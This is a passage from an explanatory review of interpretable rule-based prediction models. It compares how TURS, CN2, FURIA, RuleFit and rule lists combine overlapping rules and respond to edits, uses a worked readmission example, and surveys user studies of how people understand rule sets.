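On eight of the 31 datasets, the learned rules did not overlap. For the other 23, Yang and van Leeuwen looked at every test case that met several rules and recorded the largest disagreement between any two of those rules. They measured disagreement by adding up the differences in probability across the classes, so rules A and B would score 0.4 (0.2 for "will come back" plus 0.2 for "will not"). On most datasets the scores were close to zero. Three datasets had noticeably more disagreement, but TURS was still within 0.013 of the best ROC-AUC on each.

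In a second test, the researchers picked one of the applicable rules at random instead of using the union. ROC-AUC changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset, even where many cases met several rules. ROC-AUC changed noticeably more when they did the same with CN2.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm rarely combines rules that contradict each other. They are much weaker evidence about compounding risks, because both tests compare the rules with each other or with the union. In the earlier example of two rules that both predict 20%, the disagreement score would be zero and picking a rule at random would predict 20% for everyone in the overlap, although 40% of them came back. A more direct test would compare the predicted and actual rates among the cases in each overlap, but Yang and van Leeuwen do not report one. The first theorem implies that this kind of mismatch makes the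 total length worse, so the algorithm's objective penalizes it. How often the algorithm avoids such mismatches on medical data is unknown.

### Adding up counts and votes

The unordered version of CN2, which Clark and Boswell added to the program, also combines rules without ranking them. Each rule records how many training examples it covers in each class, and the program adds up these counts for all the rules that apply. In their example, a large, flightless creature with a beak, feathers and two legs matches two rules for birds and one for elephants. The totals are 35 birds and 10 elephants, so the program predicts a bird.

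For a patient with high urea who is 75 or older, CN2 adds rule A's 60 readmissions among 200 patients to rule B's 30 among 300, which gives 90 among 500, or 18%. This weighted average of the two risks differs from the TURS prediction only because CN2 counts the 50 shared patients twice. CN2 has the same problem with compounding, since an average can never be higher than the higher of the two risks. The main difference between the programs is that CN2 learns its rules without considering how they will combine, while TURS takes the combined prediction into account whenever it adds a rule.

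Other methods do let risks build up. Naive Bayes, which some rule learners use to settle conflicts, treats the rules as independent evidence and multiplies the odds. For the same patient, it gives a risk of 33%, slightly more than rule A alone. *Methods for Rule Conflict Resolution* (Lindgren, 2004) compared nine ways of handling conflicts, and a new method that learns recursively gave the best results.

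FURIA adds up votes. Hühn and Hüllermeier, in *FURIA*, use fuzzy rules, which can apply to a patient partly. A rule about old age might apply fully from 75 and not at all below 70, so a 73-year-old would meet it to a degree of 0.6. Each class has its own rules, and the program predicts the class with the most support:

support for a class = sum over its rules of (degree to which the rule applies × certainty of the rule)

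The certainty is close to the share of covered cases that belong to the class, with a small adjustment for rules that cover few cases. If A and B were both rules for "will come back" and had sharp limits, they would give a patient with both risk factors a support of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, compared with 0.30 for high urea alone. The second risk factor now raises the support, as a clinician would expect. The 0.40 is not a probability, though, and it means little until the reader has also added up the support for "will not come back".

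Yang and van Leeuwen object that no single rule can explain a FURIA prediction. The objection is fair, but it also applies to TURS when overlapping rules disagree, since neither a rule that predicts 30% nor one that predicts 10% explains a prediction of 14.7%. FURIA is also harder to read because it has no default rule. If no rule covers a patient, the program shortens each rule by dropping the earliest-learned condition that the patient fails and every condition learned after it. The patient's prediction then comes from a shortened rule that does not appear in the printed model.

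## What else changes when one rule is edited or deleted?

Suppose the laboratory at the invented hospital changes how it measures urea, so the doctors stop trusting rule A and someone deletes it. Yang (2024) argues in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* that deleting or editing one rule in a truly unordered rule set has "little influence" on the others, whereas the same edit in a model with a printed or hidden order may cause "a chain of effects". With two rules and four groups of patients, we can work out exactly whose prediction changes in each kind of model.

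The comparison needs one more kind, in which rules carry weights that add up. RuleFit, the method behind the 126 intensive care rules in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, builds many small decision trees, turns the paths through them into rules and fits a logistic regression to those rules:

log-odds of the outcome = starting value + the weights of all the rules that apply

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, risk ÷ (1 − risk), so adding a weight to the log-odds multiplies the odds. RuleFit also shrinks the weights and sets most of them to zero, but we can ignore this with only two rules. Fitted to the 1,000 patients, the model starts from a risk of 3%. High urea multiplies the odds by 12.3, and being 75 or older multiplies them by 1.55. For a patient with both, the model predicts a risk of 37%, which is closer to the actual 48% than the other models' predictions with these two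 rules.

### Deleting rule A and keeping the other figures

The simplest edit is to delete rule A and leave every other number unchanged. In the ranked set below, rule A ranks above rule B. The one-class set flags anyone who meets rule A or rule B.

| Model | High urea only (150) | Both (50) | 75 or older only (250) | Neither (550) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list, A first | 30% → 4% | 30% → 2.4% | 2.4% | 4% |
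| Ranked set | 30% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 10% | 4% |
| TURS | 30% → 4% | 14.7% → 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted rules | 27.6% → 3.0% | 37.1% → 4.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| One-class set | flag → no flag | flag | flag | no flag |

In every row, predictions change only for patients whom rule A covered, so it is easy to keep an edit local in any of these models, including the list. But the remaining figures may no longer be right. The list now gives a risk of 2.4% to patients with both risk factors, though nearly half of them came back. That figure came from older patients with normal urea, and the deletion made the line apply to all 300 older patients without warning.

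Rule B's 10% in TURS doesn't have this problem, because the program had already estimated it from all 300 patients. Yang's claim is true in this sense, and it is equally true of the ranked set, whose printed 10% also came from all 300.

After this edit, none of the models that give probabilities is well calibrated, as their predicted risks don't match the actual rates. There were 88 readmissions, but the predicted risks add up to about 35 in the list and the weighted model, and to 58 in TURS and the ranked set. In TURS and the ranked set, the whole shortfall comes from the default, which now applies to 150 patients with high urea but still gives a risk of 4%.

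### Recalculating after the deletion

If the program recalculates its figures from the records, all four models with probabilities become the same model, because only one rule is left and there is nothing to rank or add up. Only the amount each model changes is different. In all four, Rule B predicts 10%, and the default rises to 58 ÷ 700 = 8.3%.

In the list, all 1,000 predictions change. Older patients with normal urea go from 2.4% to 10%, although the deleted rule never applied to them. The weighted model also changes for everyone, because the regression weights are fitted together. In TURS and the ranked set, 750 predictions change, while the 250 older patients with normal urea keep theirs. The one-class set has no figures to recalculate, so the edit still affects only the 150 patients who lose their flag, 36 of whom came back.

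Deleting a rule can therefore have "little influence" on the other rules but a large influence on predictions. More than half of the hospital's patients have neither risk factor, and deleting a rule about urea doubles their predicted risk. The default is the only printed line in TURS that cannot be understood on its own, because it has an unwritten condition that no other rule applies. Yang acknowledges this by including the patients under the default in his account of what a deletion affects, along with the patients the rule covered and its overlaps.

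The effect can be large in a real model too. Yang's five-rule model predicts readmission to intensive care at Leiden University Medical Center. One rule gives 3,922 patients a risk of 1.9%, and the default gives 3,220 others a risk of 5.9%. The printed coverages imply that at least 3,032 of the 3,922 meet no other rule. Deleting the rule would move them into the default and lower the default's risk estimate to about 4% or lower, which would also change the estimate for the 3,220 patients the rule never covered.

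If the learning algorithm has worked as intended, overlapping rules predict similar risks, and deleting one barely changes the joint prediction. When the rules disagree, deleting one from a TURS model can have odd effects. If the doctors delete rule B, which is about old age, instead of rule A, the predicted risk for the 50 old people with both risk factors roughly doubles, from 14.7% to 30%. In the ranked set it stays at 30% because rule A already determined their prediction, so the hidden order keeps this edit more local than the truly unordered model does.

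Changing a rule in a list can affect other rules only if they come below it. If rule B had been at the top, deleting A would have left B's 10% unchanged and affected only the 700 patients below it. An expert who edits the first rule may have to reread the whole list, but the only other thing affected by an edit to the last rule is the default.

For a deletion followed by recalculation, the general pattern is:

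| Model | Printed figures that can change | Patients whose prediction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | every line below the deleted rule | those the deleted rule decided, and those a lower line decides |
| Ranked set | the default | those the deleted rule decided, and those under the default |
| TURS | the default | those the deleted rule covered, and those under the default |
| One-class set | none | those whom only the deleted rule covered |
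| Weighted rules | every weight | everyone |

### Moving a threshold

An expert may want to change a rule rather than delete it. Suppose the doctors think 75 is too young and raise the age in rule B to 80. Suppose also that 100 of the 300 older patients are aged 75 to 79, that all 100 have normal urea, and that 4 of the 100 came back.

In TURS, the predicted risk for those 100 patients drops from 10% to the default, which happens to stay at 4%. Rule B now covers 200 patients, 26 of whom came back, so its risk rises to 13%. The risk for an 85-year-old with normal urea therefore rises from 10% to 13%, and for one with high urea from 14.7% to 17.7%, although the edit concerned neither of them. These changes are modest, and a reader could foresee their direction.

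Predictions from a ranked set can change much more sharply after an edit. In the version where rule A predicts "will come back" and rule B predicts "will not", B had the higher F1 score, 0.45 against 0.42, so its prediction applied to the 50 patients with both risk factors. When the age in rule B is changed to 80, B covers fewer patients and its score falls to 0.31. The prediction for all 50 then switches to A's "will come back", even though they still fit both rules, since all are 80 or older and have high urea. Only 24 of the 50 came back, so the switch makes two more predictions wrong, and nobody could have foreseen it from the printed rules. This example is the strongest support for Yang's warning about chains of effects, but it depends on a change in a rule's score, which deleting a different rule would not cause.

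### Adding a rule

The most natural correction to this model would be to add rule C, "if urea is high and age is 75 or more, risk is 48%". At the top of a list, rule C gives the 50 patients a risk of 48%, as the doctors intend. Rule A no longer applies to those patients, so its risk needs to be recalculated to 24%. In the weighted model, adding C and refitting reproduces the actual rate in all four groups.

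In the other models, the new rule doesn't change any predictions. The one-class set already flags these patients. TURS still predicts 14.7%, because C adds no patients to the union. In the ranked set, C has an F1 score of 0.35, below A's 0.42, and everyone who meets C also meets A, so the program never uses C. The doctors would see their rule in the model with the correct risk beside it, but the model would still predict 30% for their patients. To get 48% from TURS, they would also have to limit rule A to patients under 75 and rule B to patients with normal urea, so that only C covers the 50 patients.

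Giving up the order of the rules has a real drawback, because people usually correct a general rule by writing an exception above it, and this works only if the exception takes priority.

### Banning a variable and learning again

Yang lets experts reject a rule because certain variables in it are irrelevant, but not edit rules directly or give any other feedback. The program deletes the rejected rule, recalculates the figures, and searches for the best replacement that does not use those variables. The remaining rules keep their conditions. A rule list would need more relearning, because the program chose each lower rule using only the patients whom the earlier rules did not cover.

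Yang chose this design so that the data would always take the "leading role", which guards against arbitrary or malicious edits. The restricted format also makes it easier to explain to a doctor what the feedback will do.

The replacement rule can still be a surprise. In the Leiden model, a physician objected to the 1.9% rule because one of its conditions was at least two platelet counts in the first 24 hours. The program changed that condition to at least two white cell counts and kept the other two conditions. The new rule covers 3,958 patients and still predicts 1.9%. If the physician's objection was that the number of blood tests doesn't indicate a patient's health, it applies equally to the new rule. In the second case, the program removed a rule that gave patients with many white blood cells a high risk of 16.2%. Its replacement gives a low risk of 3.0% to a different group, patients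 with no recent measurement of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

Both results follow from what the program optimizes. It searches for the most useful new rule given the rest of the model, whether or not that rule covers the same patients as the old one. The data also usually contain variables closely related to a banned one, and the Leiden records had 550 features. The same problem can occur with RuleFit. It selected its 126 intensive care rules from about 2,000, so a program that deletes one and refits from the full list may bring back a nearly identical rule that previously had a weight of zero.

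### When should the data have the last word?

Constrained relearning suits a variable that reflects only how records were kept. If the number of platelet counts really is irrelevant, relearning can find a better replacement in the data, and the new model's accuracy is a fair test of that replacement.

Deleting the asthma rule and relearning the model works badly. Hospital patients with asthma did die less often in the Pittsburgh data, so a program that relearns from the same data will find the same pattern. If the asthma variable were banned, the program could still pick up the pattern through medication or earlier hospital visits, if the records contained them. At best, the model would treat people with asthma as having average risk, so somebody has to add their higher risk by hand.

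Overriding a rule's risk is difficult in TURS because Yang and van Leeuwen take the risks straight from patient counts. A doctor could add the rule "if the patient has asthma", but the program would print a low risk next to it. Overwriting that number would change the prediction only for patients who meet no other rule, because the model uses the patient counts, not the printed risks, to calculate predictions for patients who meet several rules. To apply the override to every patient with asthma, someone would have to check for asthma before consulting the other rules, which puts one rule above the rest. A list or a weighted model can accept an expert's number without this workaround, though a later refit would overwrite it unless the program holds it fixed.

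*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* compares how clinicians rank each rule's group of patients with how the groups rank by actual death rates, and weakens the rules for which the two rankings differ most. The strictest version discards those rules. The program then fits the remaining weights to the data. Clinicians can therefore use this method to weaken or remove a pattern's effect, but not to reverse it.

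Yang suggests richer kinds of feedback for future work. Doctors could look at the patients a rule covers and exclude one who does not belong, or name a risk factor the rule should include. If the best rule with that factor scored worse than the original, the doctors would at least learn that their data do not support their belief, though the data might be flawed.

### What to recheck after an edit

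Calibration needs to be checked within groups of patients, because predictions can be right in total but far off for one group. After rule A is deleted and the model is fully recalculated, the predicted risks add up to 88 readmissions, exactly the number that occurred. For the 200 patients with high urea, however, they add up to about 17, although 60 of those patients were readmitted. The groups most worth checking are the patients the old rule covered, those in its overlaps with other rules, and those who now fall under the default. A hospital should also check any group it has a separate reason to worry about, such as patients with asthma.

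The check should use patients who played no part in the editing. Yang showed the physician rules and risks from 9,737 training patients, then compared the model before and after editing on another 2,435 whose data the physician never saw. This protection gradually disappears if people edit repeatedly and keep whatever raises the test score, because they are then using the test patients to choose the edits.

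Even an untouched test set can mislead if it comes from the same source as the training data. Yang's test patients were a random fifth of one hospital's records for 2020, so they would share any quirk of that data. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, the intensive care study, removed the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most. Accuracy then fell on held-out patients from the original data, which covered 2001 to 2008, but rose on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. A team that looked only at the first test would have undone a good edit. Some of the disagreement came from a coding fault that gave intubated patients the lowest possible coma score, although nobody could assess their responsiveness.

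In the same experiment, however, keeping only the 53 rules on which clinicians and the data agreed best lowered accuracy on the newer data as well. All the patients came from one medical center, so the gains show that the edited model performed better after recoding and the passage of time, but not that it would work at another hospital.

### US guidance on reviewing and changing models

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but the law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. One of the four conditions for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends a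 plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or variable. It does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because clinicians would have too little time for review. Readable rules therefore help but are not enough, and a rule that uses a day of breathing rates from a bedside monitor would probably make the software a regulated device anyway, because another condition excludes programs that analyze such signals. The FDA's final guidance on changing a regulated device after release dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can get specific future changes authorized in advance by submitting a plan. The plan must provide for test data kept separate from development, checks that performance does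 not get worse elsewhere, monitoring of patient subgroups and a way to reverse the change. A change outside the plan usually needs a new submission, so a manufacturer could not let doctors rewrite rules freely. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency aims to finalize it in fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

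## Do people understand rule sets?

A clinician has to understand what a model predicts, and for whom, before they can review its advice or edit one of its rules. Most participants in experiments on this kind of understanding were students or paid online volunteers, so the results are better evidence about how people read rules than about how experts judge them.

### How researchers measure understanding

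Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, argue that comprehensibility is subjective, so nobody can measure it directly. Researchers instead give people a model, ask questions about it, and record how many answers are correct and how long each takes. Many also ask how difficult the question felt or how confident the person was.

The questions take several forms. The invented hospital's rule list gives a risk of 30% if urea is high, otherwise 2.4% if the patient is 75 or older, and otherwise 4%. Researchers could ask about it in these ways:

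| Task | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What risk does the model give an 80-year-old with high urea? | 30% |
| Verification | Does the model give a 78-year-old with normal urea a risk of 4%? | No, 2.4% |
| Counterfactual | Would the 80-year-old's risk change if their urea were normal? | Yes, to 2.4% |
| Partial information | If you know only that a patient is 80, can you be sure of the prediction? | No, it depends on urea |
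| Description | Which patients get a risk of 2.4%? | Those aged 75 or more with normal urea |

The first three questions are about one patient, and a list makes them fairly easy because the reader can stop at the first line that applies. The last two are about everyone a line might cover, so the reader also has to consider the earlier lines. Whether sets or lists do better in an experiment can therefore depend on which questions the researchers ask.

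### 47 students, sets and lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the experiment usually cited as evidence that people understand rule sets better than rule lists. They recruited 47 students from a Stanford data mining course, who already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work. Each student saw one model learned from the medical data, either a rule set from Interpretable Decision Sets or a rule list from a program called Bayesian Decision Lists.

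Ten of the twelve questions were true-or-false and gave only partial information. An example is whether you can be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. You can't, because the rule in the example also requires the patient to be 50 or older.

For the other two questions, the students had to describe, in plain language, all the characteristics of patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked each description right or wrong. A right answer had to explain all the rules for the disease and correctly reflect the logic connecting them. The evaluators agreed on 89% of the descriptions, and the researchers left out the rest.

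| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The difference in correct descriptions is far too large to be due to chance, even with 47 students. The times and word counts for descriptions of the list are less reliable. The students wrote 94 descriptions and the researchers kept about 84, so if the groups were equal in size, only about seven correct descriptions came from students with the list.

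An example list in the same paper shows why the lists were hard to describe. Three of its lines predict depression, and each applies only to people who didn't match an earlier line, including lines for other diseases. A correct description of the depression patients would be something like: people at risk of depression, unless they are smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness; people with headaches and dizziness, unless they meet that first exception or are 60 or older with a BMI above a certain level; and people prone to tiredness, unless they meet either exception or visit the doctor often. In the example rule set, depression patients are those who are at risk of depression and have had it before, or who have a high BMI, high blood pressure and no insurance.

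Students with a list most often went wrong by ignoring the earlier rules, the same mistake as reading the hospital's 2.4% line as the risk for everyone aged 75 or more. Some described one disease in terms of another, for example writing that patients without a lung cancer diagnosis probably have depression. Others explained only one of several rules for a disease. Students with a rule set also did this, and sometimes left out one of a rule's conditions.

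### What else differed between the two models?

Different programs produced the list and the set shown to the students, so the two models differed in content as well as structure. The list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. Its 11 rules covered four diseases, or nearly three per disease, while the set had 12 rules for six diseases, or two per disease. A student describing a disease from the list therefore had more rules to explain on average, even apart from their order.

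The difference in length probably favored the list. The list's average effective length of 8.5 conditions also counts the conditions in earlier rules. If its rules were similar in length, they had about 1.4 printed conditions each, or about 16 in total, compared with about 38 in the set. The students with the set had more than twice as much to read and still did better, which makes it more likely that the "else" structure caused much of the difficulty.

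The marking is a more serious problem. The program used F1 scores to choose between overlapping rules, so the set had a hidden order. A full description of the patients predicted to have depression would have to exclude those for whom a higher-ranked rule predicts something else. Under the marking guidelines, students had to respect the logic of the printed rules, but Lakkaraju and colleagues do not mention requiring them to explain the tie-break. So apparently only the students with the list had to account for the ranking of the rules.

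The omission may not matter much for this model, since at most 9% of patients needed the tie-break. But the experiment shows only that people understand the printed rules, which is easier than understanding a rule set with a hidden order.

A fairer experiment would present the same model in both formats. The second line of the hospital's list could become "if age is 75 or more and urea is not high, risk is 2.4%", so that the list and the set make identical predictions. The set would be longer because it states the exceptions that the list leaves implicit. If people still described the set more accurately, the researchers could be confident that the format was responsible.

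### Seventy undergraduates make predictions

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) used forward simulation, which should suit rule lists better. A multi-value rule can accept several values of a feature in one condition, such as "the state is California or Texas". One rule covering four states and two marital statuses can therefore replace eight ordinary rules.

Wang surveyed 70 undergraduates who were a few weeks into a machine learning class, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student used a model from each of five programs to predict whether two credit card customers would default. Students gave the most correct answers with the multi-value sets and Bayesian Rule Sets, another kind of rule set, and the fewest with the rule list.

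The list's length doesn't explain this, because on the credit card data the lists averaged 15 conditions, fewer than the models from three of the other four programs. Wang hypothesizes that the "else if" structure made the list harder to understand.

Something other than order may have made the list of 15 conditions difficult for students. Wang counts the models from CBA, one of the other programs, as unordered, but Lakkaraju and colleagues treat them as lists. If Lakkaraju and colleagues are right, students did better with a list of about 35 conditions than with the shorter one.

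The multi-value sets have rules for one class only, so the rules can't conflict. The students' success with them is good evidence that people can understand one-class sets, but little evidence that people can understand sets in which one rule predicts 30% and another predicts 10% for the same patient.

### What makes a rule set slow to read?

Lage and colleagues varied one kind of complexity at a time, which avoids comparing two unrelated models. They wrote rule sets by hand about imaginary aliens. In the clinical version, each line matched an alien's symptoms to suitable types of drug. Participants recommended a drug, checked a recommendation, or said whether changing one symptom would make a recommendation right or wrong. Another version used meals instead of drugs.

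The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 in each of six experiments. After a tutorial, participants had two chances to answer a set of three practice questions without a mistake. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, along with six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367 people.

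They tested three kinds of complexity:

- **New concepts.** Some rule sets used between one and five intermediate concepts, each standing for a combination of symptoms. The rules either referred to a concept by a name defined elsewhere or wrote the combination out in full.
- **Size.** The sets had two, five or ten lines, and each line recommended two or five things.
- **Repeated terms.** The alien's symptoms appeared between two and five times in the rules.

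New concepts slowed people down most, by about 6 seconds each. An extra line added about 1 second and an extra item in a line's recommendation added about 2 seconds, but the effect of size was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each repetition added 1 or 2 seconds, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. That may be because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent longer on harder models instead of making more mistakes. But people got significantly fewer counterfactual questions right than forward simulation questions, and usually took longer over them.

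To the researchers' surprise, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination was written out in full than when it was given a name. Looking up an unfamiliar definition may take longer than reading a long line. Clinicians may not be slowed by a name like "septic shock", which they already know. But a learned concept with an invented name, such as "risk pattern 3", could slow them as much as the unfamiliar names slowed the participants.

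The size result also has a limited scope because Lage and colleagues lengthened the recommendations but not the conditions, which readers can skim for the symptoms they need. They did not test how much harder a rule becomes when it has five conditions instead of two, which a clinician checking a learned rule would want to know.

Piltaver and colleagues found that the difficulty of a question about a model can depend more on the part of the model a reader needs than on the size of the whole model. They gave 69 people, including data-mining experts and novices, 98 questions about decision trees with between 3 and 11 endpoints. The best predictor of difficulty was how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer. This is consistent with the argument for falling rule lists, where a doctor looking for the highest-risk patients needs only the top lines.

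### Is it worth penalizing overlap?

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their algorithm to penalize overlap partly because they thought this would make rule sets easier to understand. Lage and colleagues regard overlap as an indirect measure of how often terms repeat. Repetition barely slowed the participants in their study, so the researchers suggest that designers focus more on length and new concepts.

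This weakens the case for a heavy penalty on overlap. A program can often remove overlap only by adding conditions, as when it splits rule A by age. In the experiments on Interpretable Decision Sets, the version with rules twice as long had less than half the overlap. If extra length slows readers down but repetition barely does, a strong penalty could make the model harder to read.

But repetition differs from overlap. Rules A and B share no feature, yet 50 patients meet both. After the split, "urea is high" appears twice and no patient meets both rules. The experiment shows that people can cope with seeing a term several times. The researchers did not vary how often the rules conflicted, so their results do not show whether people can also cope with two rules that give different predictions for the same patient.

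So the main reason to limit overlap is to avoid conflicting predictions, not to save reading time. Interpretable Decision Sets also penalizes overlap between rules that predict the same class, which is hard to justify on this evidence, since a patient who meets two lung cancer rules gets the same prediction from both. Its penalty for overlap between rules that predict different classes still makes sense, especially if the program settles conflicts with a ranking that readers can't see.

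### Would a table be easier?

Rules can be presented as tables or trees as well as sentences. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several features. Participants had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They did significantly better with tables than with the other formats on accuracy, speed and confidence, and found tables easiest to use.

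The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, according to Piltaver and colleagues. The tables were "single-hit" tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry, so readers don't have to remember the order of the entries or settle conflicts between them. The hospital's four groups and their actual readmission rates would make such a table.

The drawback of a table is that each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of entries, so two features make four entries and ten make 1,024, unless some can be merged. A table is therefore a good choice for a small model but impractical for many larger ones.

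Older studies do not all favor tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes two earlier experiments. In one, trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies. In the other, structured if-then-else text worked better than both when people had to find the conditions for a particular action.

A rule set can be laid out as a table without becoming a single-hit table. Each feature has its own column and each rule its own row, so all the conditions about blood pressure, for example, line up. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested this with 338 online participants from the United States and Britain. Each participant saw the same 18 rules about eight features, either as ordinary text or in one of three layouts with aligned columns. The aligned layouts used text,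 colored symbols or both.

In the first task, participants were given a condition and looked for a prediction, for example the most common prediction among rules that matched a person with high calcium. They took about 40 seconds per question when the rules were in ordinary text, and about 19 seconds less when the rules were in aligned columns. In the second task, they were given a prediction and looked for its most common conditions, and the columns saved between 7 and 11 seconds. Replacing words with symbols made little difference in the first task and saved about 4 seconds in the second.

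Accuracy hardly changed. It was close to 100% for every layout in the first task, even though an earlier version of the paper described lists of more than about ten rules as "surprisingly daunting". Like the results of Lage and colleagues, this suggests that longer rule sets mostly slow careful readers down, at least on simple questions.

To answer these questions, participants had to count and compare rules. They did not have to work out a single prediction for a person who met several conflicting rules, so the experiment didn't test whether columns would help with that. Aligned columns still look like an easy improvement for anyone checking a long rule set, because they don't change the rules or the predictions.

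### Rules or weights?

More recent work compares rules with weights, the numbers by which a linear model multiplies each feature before adding up the results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to judge wine quality and whether mushrooms are edible, using six features for each task, and then made simpler models to explain the networks. The rules came from small decision trees. Each participant saw a tree, a set of weights, or a random mixture of the two.

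The researchers first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud. Students given a tree started at the top and compared each value with the printed threshold until they reached an answer. When the researchers hid the tree, students tried to follow it from memory and sometimes recalled the wrong feature or threshold. One student used 0.56 as a threshold instead of 0.72. Students given weights either did rough mental arithmetic or ignored the exact numbers and remembered which features raised or lowered the answer.

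The main experiment had 340 online participants, after 300 others failed a comprehension check. Each person made 40 predictions of the neural network's output, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Forward simulation | Tree visible | Tree hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

These scores slightly understate how well people read the trees. The trees agreed with the neural networks on 90% of cases, so someone who followed a tree perfectly would score 90%. If participants relied only on the tree, they followed it correctly about 86% of the time for mushrooms and 81% for wine.

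Hiding the weights made no significant difference, so people seem to remember weights better than rules. Which format helped more depended on the data. On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation were more accurate with the tree than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). On the wine data, people working from memory did better if they had seen weights than if they had seen a tree (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers think rules suited the mushroom data because its patterns were less linear, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. In a hospital, then, clinicians should have the rules in front of them when they use a model, rather than having to remember them from training.

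The participants then made 40 counterfactual changes, altering one feature each time to try to reverse the network's answer. For wine, those with a tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those with weights. Some students in the earlier study had changed the feature at the top of the tree, and others the last one on the path. Some repeated an earlier change even if it didn't suit the new case.

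A failure didn't always mean that a participant had misread the rules. A participant could move a value past the printed threshold, as the tree required, and still fail because the neural network had a different threshold. That can't happen when the rules themselves make the predictions. The low score is therefore a reason for caution about using rules to explain another model, but it is weaker evidence about rule-based models.

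Each case also followed a single path through a tree, so participants never had to combine overlapping rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that rule lists and rule sets may pose different difficulties, and leave these for future work.

### High scores on an easy question

A small finance study shows how much a comprehension score depends on the question. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with equations that predict loan defaults and online fraud, and simplified each one into three more readable forms. The loan equation had 42 features, which they cut to seven before making these versions:

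- A directional rule predicts default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on for all seven features.
- A scorecard gives between one and five points for each of seven yes-or-no conditions, and flags a loan that gets at least 11 points out of 17.
- A tally flags a loan if at least six of the seven conditions hold.

The researchers then surveyed 36 people, most of them finance professionals or AI researchers. For every format, including the shortened equation, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People also rated all three simplified forms easier to understand than the equation.

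The question was an easy one, though, because it asked about one condition at a time. The directional rule looks like an ordinary rule in which all seven conditions must hold, but the model behind it calculates a score:

score = product of the features that raise the risk ÷ product of the features that lower it

A loan can get a high score even when one of the seven conditions is false, if the other values are extreme enough. Someone who thought all seven had to be true could still answer the researchers' question correctly. To detect this misunderstanding, the researchers would have had to ask for predictions about complete cases.

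Preferences differed by profession. The 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and one of the two points systems in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% of theirs and a points system in 72%. The groups were small and this part of the study was exploratory, but the difference is a reason to ask the intended users which format they want instead of relying on the developers' preferences.

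However, preference is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers measured performance with PR-AUC, a score that is higher when a model finds the rare positive cases without raising many false alarms. On the loan data, the shortened equation scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300, while a random ranking would score about 0.10. The participants did not know these figures when they chose.

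### Would a clinician notice a wrong rule?

All these experiments checked people's answers against the model's logic, whether or not the model was right. Someone who read the Pittsburgh asthma rule and answered "low risk" for a patient with asthma would be marked correct.

Several of the researchers deliberately kept participants from relying on subject knowledge. Lage and colleagues used imaginary aliens, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". Yuan and colleagues started with a real set of rules about diabetes, but people in a pilot study could guess the answers without paying much attention to the rules. For the main experiment, they renamed features such as age and BMI after minerals. This made the test a better measure of reading, but it also took away the knowledge a doctor would use to recognize a bad rule. Lage and colleagues say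 future studies should examine tasks such as finding a model's errors.

To test this directly, researchers could give clinicians a model with a few rules known to be wrong and ask which they would change. Some of the wrong rules should sound plausible, because readers may trust those too easily. The researchers would also need to tell the clinicians what decision the model will inform, since the asthma rule was dangerous only for some decisions.

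Studies of whether people understand rule sets should count false alarms as well as missed errors. A clinician who reads the hospital's 2.4% line alone will probably object to it, although it is correct. If experts made fewer mistaken objections when the same model was written as a set, that would help those who want to correct models, even if they found the same number of wrong rules in both formats.

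A truly unordered rule set would need a further test on patients who meet the conditions of more than one rule. Each rule is easy to read separately, but a reader can't work out from the printed risks of 30% and 10% that a patient who meets both conditions gets 14.7%. A clinician could understand both rules and still fail a forward simulation question about this patient, unless the hospital also printed the figures for the overlap.

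## Can readable rules win trust they do not deserve?

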